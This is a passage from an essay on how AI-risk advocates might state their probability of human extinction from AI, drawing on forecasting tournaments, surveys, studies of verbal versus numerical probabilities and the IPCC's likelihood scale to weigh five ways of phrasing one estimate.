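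A long forecasting record wouldn't show whether someone estimates small risks accurately, even if it covered the right subject. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second overstates every risk smaller than that, sometimes enormously. Yet it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse by a standard scoring rule.

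That example is a better argument against trusting someone who says 1 percent than against trusting Ruth. By the same formula, only about ten thousand forecasts would be needed to expose someone who never went below 10 percent. But nobody has ten thousand forecasts about events like human extinction, so the first problem, the lack of similar cases, remains.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how much forecasters disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Few changed their minds, despite cash rewards for persuading others. Among the AI experts, the middle half of estimates for extinction by AI this century ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

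The institute has since asked a new panel about AI catastrophes in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the results of a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, including forecasts that assume slow or rapid progress by 2030. In September it added an automated dashboard, which takes the median of forecasts from four leading AI models. Here are the medians from both panels and the dashboard:

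| Who gave the forecast | What AI does | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Causes human extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Causes human extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026 | Kills over 10% of people | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same, if progress is slow | Kills over 10% of people | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | Kills over 10% of people | 1% | 5% | 10% |
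| Four AI models, September 2026 | Kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Anything that kills everyone also kills at least a tenth of people, so the 2026 experts should put extinction at no more than 5 percent this century. If Ruth's 10 percent covers the same period, her estimate is at least twice the median expert's, and it would be fair for her to tell her readers that.

Neither group has proved better at forecasting, which may make these figures harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions that had come due by September 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result the experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters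 2.3 percent. People's accuracy on the 38 questions was also unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was.

This weakens one reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities create accountability because we can see who keeps getting AI progress right. We can, but we can't yet tell from this whose extinction estimate to believe. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that the next task is to learn how their accuracy declines on stranger ones. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, doubts that data can help much with extinction estimates. A trend in deaths caused by present AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would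 be no evidence about the future systems people fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown any of these estimates to be accurate, but that is no reason for Ruth to keep hers to herself. They ask forecasters to explain how they reached their figures, not to stop publishing, and they object only to basing public policy on those figures. Ruth's 10 percent may be a hopeless measure of the risk, but it is still an accurate report of what she thinks, which readers would otherwise have to guess from her headline.

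But she wants them to support a law, and her guess can't justify one by itself. One reader of the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger if nobody can estimate the risk. In a note to the essay, they say that the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict freedom. Someone who thinks AI companies are gambling with everyone else's lives would put the burden on the companies. More accurate forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about who has to justify themselves to whom.

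### Too much authority, or too little alarm

People tend to trust a risk more when it has a number attached, which was Gold's complaint about Hubinger's figure. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and then said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Anyone who hears both statements knows how seriously to take the figure, but an editor can easily cut the second.

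Advocates can make readers less likely to mistake a guess for a measurement by putting the doubt in the same clause as the number, as in "my guess is one in ten". A simple fraction probably helps too, since "10.4 percent" sounds measured. Some readers will still assume the number came from a model.

Other critics fear that a low number will make people complacent. An Irish Times columnist asked in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (September 2026) whether to bother with a pension. The subheading put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at almost 90 percent and advised readers to make the most of it. (Hubinger had said "within the next decade", so the joke moved his deadline forward by about six years.) Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 15 percent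 was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

Some research supports this worry. Jenkins and colleagues describe a study in which people were more willing to take a medicine when they saw the chances of side effects, all 14 percent or less, as numbers instead of words. But in another study with high probabilities, such as a 73 to 83 percent chance of a volcanic eruption, more people recommended evacuation when they read numbers than when they read words. Together, these results suggest that people worry less about small risks and more about large ones when they see numbers instead of words.

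Someone who reads "one in ten" and keeps paying into his pension has understood Ruth correctly, because on her view he will probably need it. If he would have signed her petition only while he believed the chance was 60 percent, the signature she loses would have rested on a mistake. Her figure would probably also reassure quite a few people, since the median answer in Rethink Priorities' poll was 15 percent. She can reduce the risk of complacency by adding a comparison, such as an airline on which one flight in ten crashes.

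### Words, numbers and ranges

Jenkins and colleagues ran three experiments on what happens to a forecaster's reputation when something improbable occurs. In the first, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist said it was "unlikely" that the lava would travel 3.5 kilometres, or gave this a "20% likelihood", or used both expressions, in either order. The lava then went further. Trust in the volcanologist fell in every group, least among people who had read only the number and most among those who had read only "unlikely". It fell significantly more with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone.

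The other two experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used floods and forest fires. A forecaster who said "10–30% likelihood" did as well as one who said "20%", and narrowing the range to 15–25% made no difference. So giving an honest range doesn't seem to hurt a speaker, at least in this situation. The format also had little effect on what people said they would do about evacuating or buying insurance.

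If the unlikely event Ruth warns about happens, nobody will be left to rate her credibility, so the result matters more for the smaller predictions she makes in the meantime, such as a 20 percent chance of a serious AI accident next year. Another study by the same researchers comes closest to testing the opposite problem, where a disaster she emphasizes never happens. In that study, a "likely" event failed to occur, and the format made no difference.

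A second drawback of "unlikely" is that it can make a speaker seem to disagree with her colleagues. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues investigated this in eight experiments with 4,150 people, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 British residents imagined a scientist at a round-table discussion describing a rise in temperature as either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 20 percent, but 48 percent thought the scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with her colleagues, compared with 22 percent for "a small possibility". This is probably because people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who has just sounded too sure.

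In a later experiment, 802 people read a forecast from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. They thought more scientists would agree with it when the wording was "a small probability" or "10–33% probability" than when it was "unlikely". All the versions worried them about equally, which is some evidence against the concern that numbers reassure people too much. The effect on agreement was weaker when the forecast went beyond what people expected, so it may be weaker for forecasts of extinction, which go beyond what many readers expect.

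Juanchich and colleagues recommend "a small probability" over "unlikely" because "unlikely" makes climate scientists seem more divided than they are. AI researchers, however, really are divided about extinction. Ruth has good reason to prefer "a small chance" because it draws attention to the danger, but she shouldn't use it to suggest that researchers agree.

The format also affects the numbers people give. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5 percent among people who answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of very rare events. This is more reason to doubt polls than to doubt Ruth, but she should probably ask herself whether "10 percent" was just the smallest number that felt natural.

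### The IPCC's scale

The IPCC deals with some of these problems by defining its probability terms numerically. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent, "very unlikely" at most 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent. Authors rate their confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence they have and how well it agrees. Hundreds of scientists can therefore use "likely" in the same sense in one report, and readers can look up what it means.

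AI safety groups could copy this, starting with shared definitions of extinction, takeover and catastrophe. The separate confidence rating would be particularly useful, because "10 percent, with very low confidence" describes most people's position much better than "10 percent" alone.

The IPCC's likelihood words would suit Ruth badly. Her 10 percent is just low enough to count as "very unlikely" on this scale. A leaflet that called AI extinction "very unlikely" would be accurate, but it wouldn't show why she had printed it. The IPCC also generally reserves these words for findings in which its authors have high confidence, so a panel that followed its rules strictly might refuse to apply any of the words to AI extinction. Most readers also never look up the definitions.

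### One view in five forms

Suppose Ruth's 10 percent covers the rest of this century. She could express it in at least five ways:

1. "AI could kill us all."
2. "There's a small but real chance that AI kills us all."
3. "I think there's a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone."
4. "I think there's a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone this century, or one in five if companies build superintelligence the way they're going."
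5. "I think there is about a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, and about 20 percent if companies build superintelligence the way they're going. I could defend anything from 3 to 25 percent for the first figure. It comes from three guesses multiplied together: a 50 percent chance that somebody builds it, 80 percent that it then takes control, and 25 percent that everyone dies if it does. None of these is a measurement. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In 2022, superforecasters gave 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100."

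The range in the fifth version comes from varying the guesses. If Ruth lowers them to 30, 50 and 20 percent, the product is 3 percent, and if she raises them to 70, 90 and 40 percent, it is about 25 percent. This range is generous, because the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

At an ordinary speaking pace, the third version takes about five seconds, the fourth ten and the fifth more than forty. How well each works depends on where she says it:

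| Version | Ten-second advert | Interview | Testimony to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slogan | Easy to remember, but viewers have to guess the odds | Prompts "So you think it will happen?", which she can then answer | Gives them nothing to weigh against other dangers |
| 2. Words | Sounds less alarmist, but viewers may hear anything from 1 to 50 percent | Seems evasive if the presenter wants a figure | Two members can agree with it and mean different things |
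| 3. Number | Corrects the worst misunderstanding and leaves five seconds for something else | Leads naturally to "How do you know?" | Too bare, with no date or grounds |
| 4. Event, date and condition | Fills the whole slot, and viewers may mix up the two figures | Short enough to broadcast whole, though an editor may cut the condition | A good opening, but members will ask for the basis |
| 5. Full statement | Doesn't fit | Too long for one answer, but useful for follow-up questions | Lets members challenge each guess, though opponents can quote 0.38 percent alone |

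Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation matters most in testimony, because a legislator who votes for a law has to defend it to people who have never heard of Ruth. A legislator who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent instead of 80 can redo her calculation and get 1.25 percent, whereas with the first three versions he can only believe her or not.

The fifth version also gives her new ways to mislead. Her own 10 percent would look moderate or even relaxed if she swapped the survey's median for its mean of 16.2 percent, or if she quoted the Harvard audience, whose median before the talk was about 50 percent according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In testimony she should give both the survey's median and its mean, and leave out the Harvard audience because its members had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone.

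Reporters often quote only the top of a range, so "3 to 25 percent" may become "up to 25 percent". Advocates should therefore state their single figure before the range.

### When to say it

The mildest rule would be for advocates to give their probability when asked. Amodei does this even though he hates the term. Yudkowsky would probably rather answer with a policy, and Nanda once declined to answer. Nanda's reason was fair for someone with no settled view, and "I don't know" is an honest answer. That answer is less satisfactory from someone who has a number but withholds it because it sounds too low. The rule works reasonably well in interviews but doesn't help people who read a leaflet, because they have no one to ask.

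A stricter rule would have advocates disclose their probabilities by default with every warning. People who enjoy forecasting might welcome this. Gold and Yudkowsky would reject it because it would press people to produce numbers they had never really thought about. It would also make joint statements nearly impossible. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement would have had to include some 350 probabilities, each with its own definition and deadline. Nate Soares might object that arguments over whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent distract officials from what both camps agree on.

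Advocates could instead disclose their probability whenever the audience would probably guess it wrong. Under this rule Ruth should print her number on the leaflet, but she needn't repeat it at a meeting where everyone knows it. The rule also applies to someone who thinks extinction is 90 percent likely and talks to ministers about "serious risks". Campaigners who think exaggerated fear saves lives would reject the rule because it would correct the misunderstanding they rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor might say that it replaces one false impression with another, because readers who had overestimated Ruth's credence may now overestimate how much she knows. The main practical difficulty is that speakers are bad at judging what strangers will infer. Ruth can address this by asking the next twenty people at her stall what they think her number is.

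Gold's rule would be to give reasons instead of numbers, and a story from Harford supports it. A mainframe computer maker carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but its planners never seriously asked what form that power would take. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have warned them about laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a legislator who knows the risk is 10 percent still doesn't know whether to worry about stolen software, automated laboratories or a race between two companies.

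But a listener can't infer an advocate's probability from her reasons alone. Ruth and Soares could give the same arguments for fearing superintelligence, even though he expects it to kill everyone and she thinks people would more likely than not survive. Forecasters would reject Gold's rule for that reason, and also because nobody can score an argument afterwards. Ruth can give both her reasons and a number, since "my guess is one in ten" takes up only one line of the leaflet.
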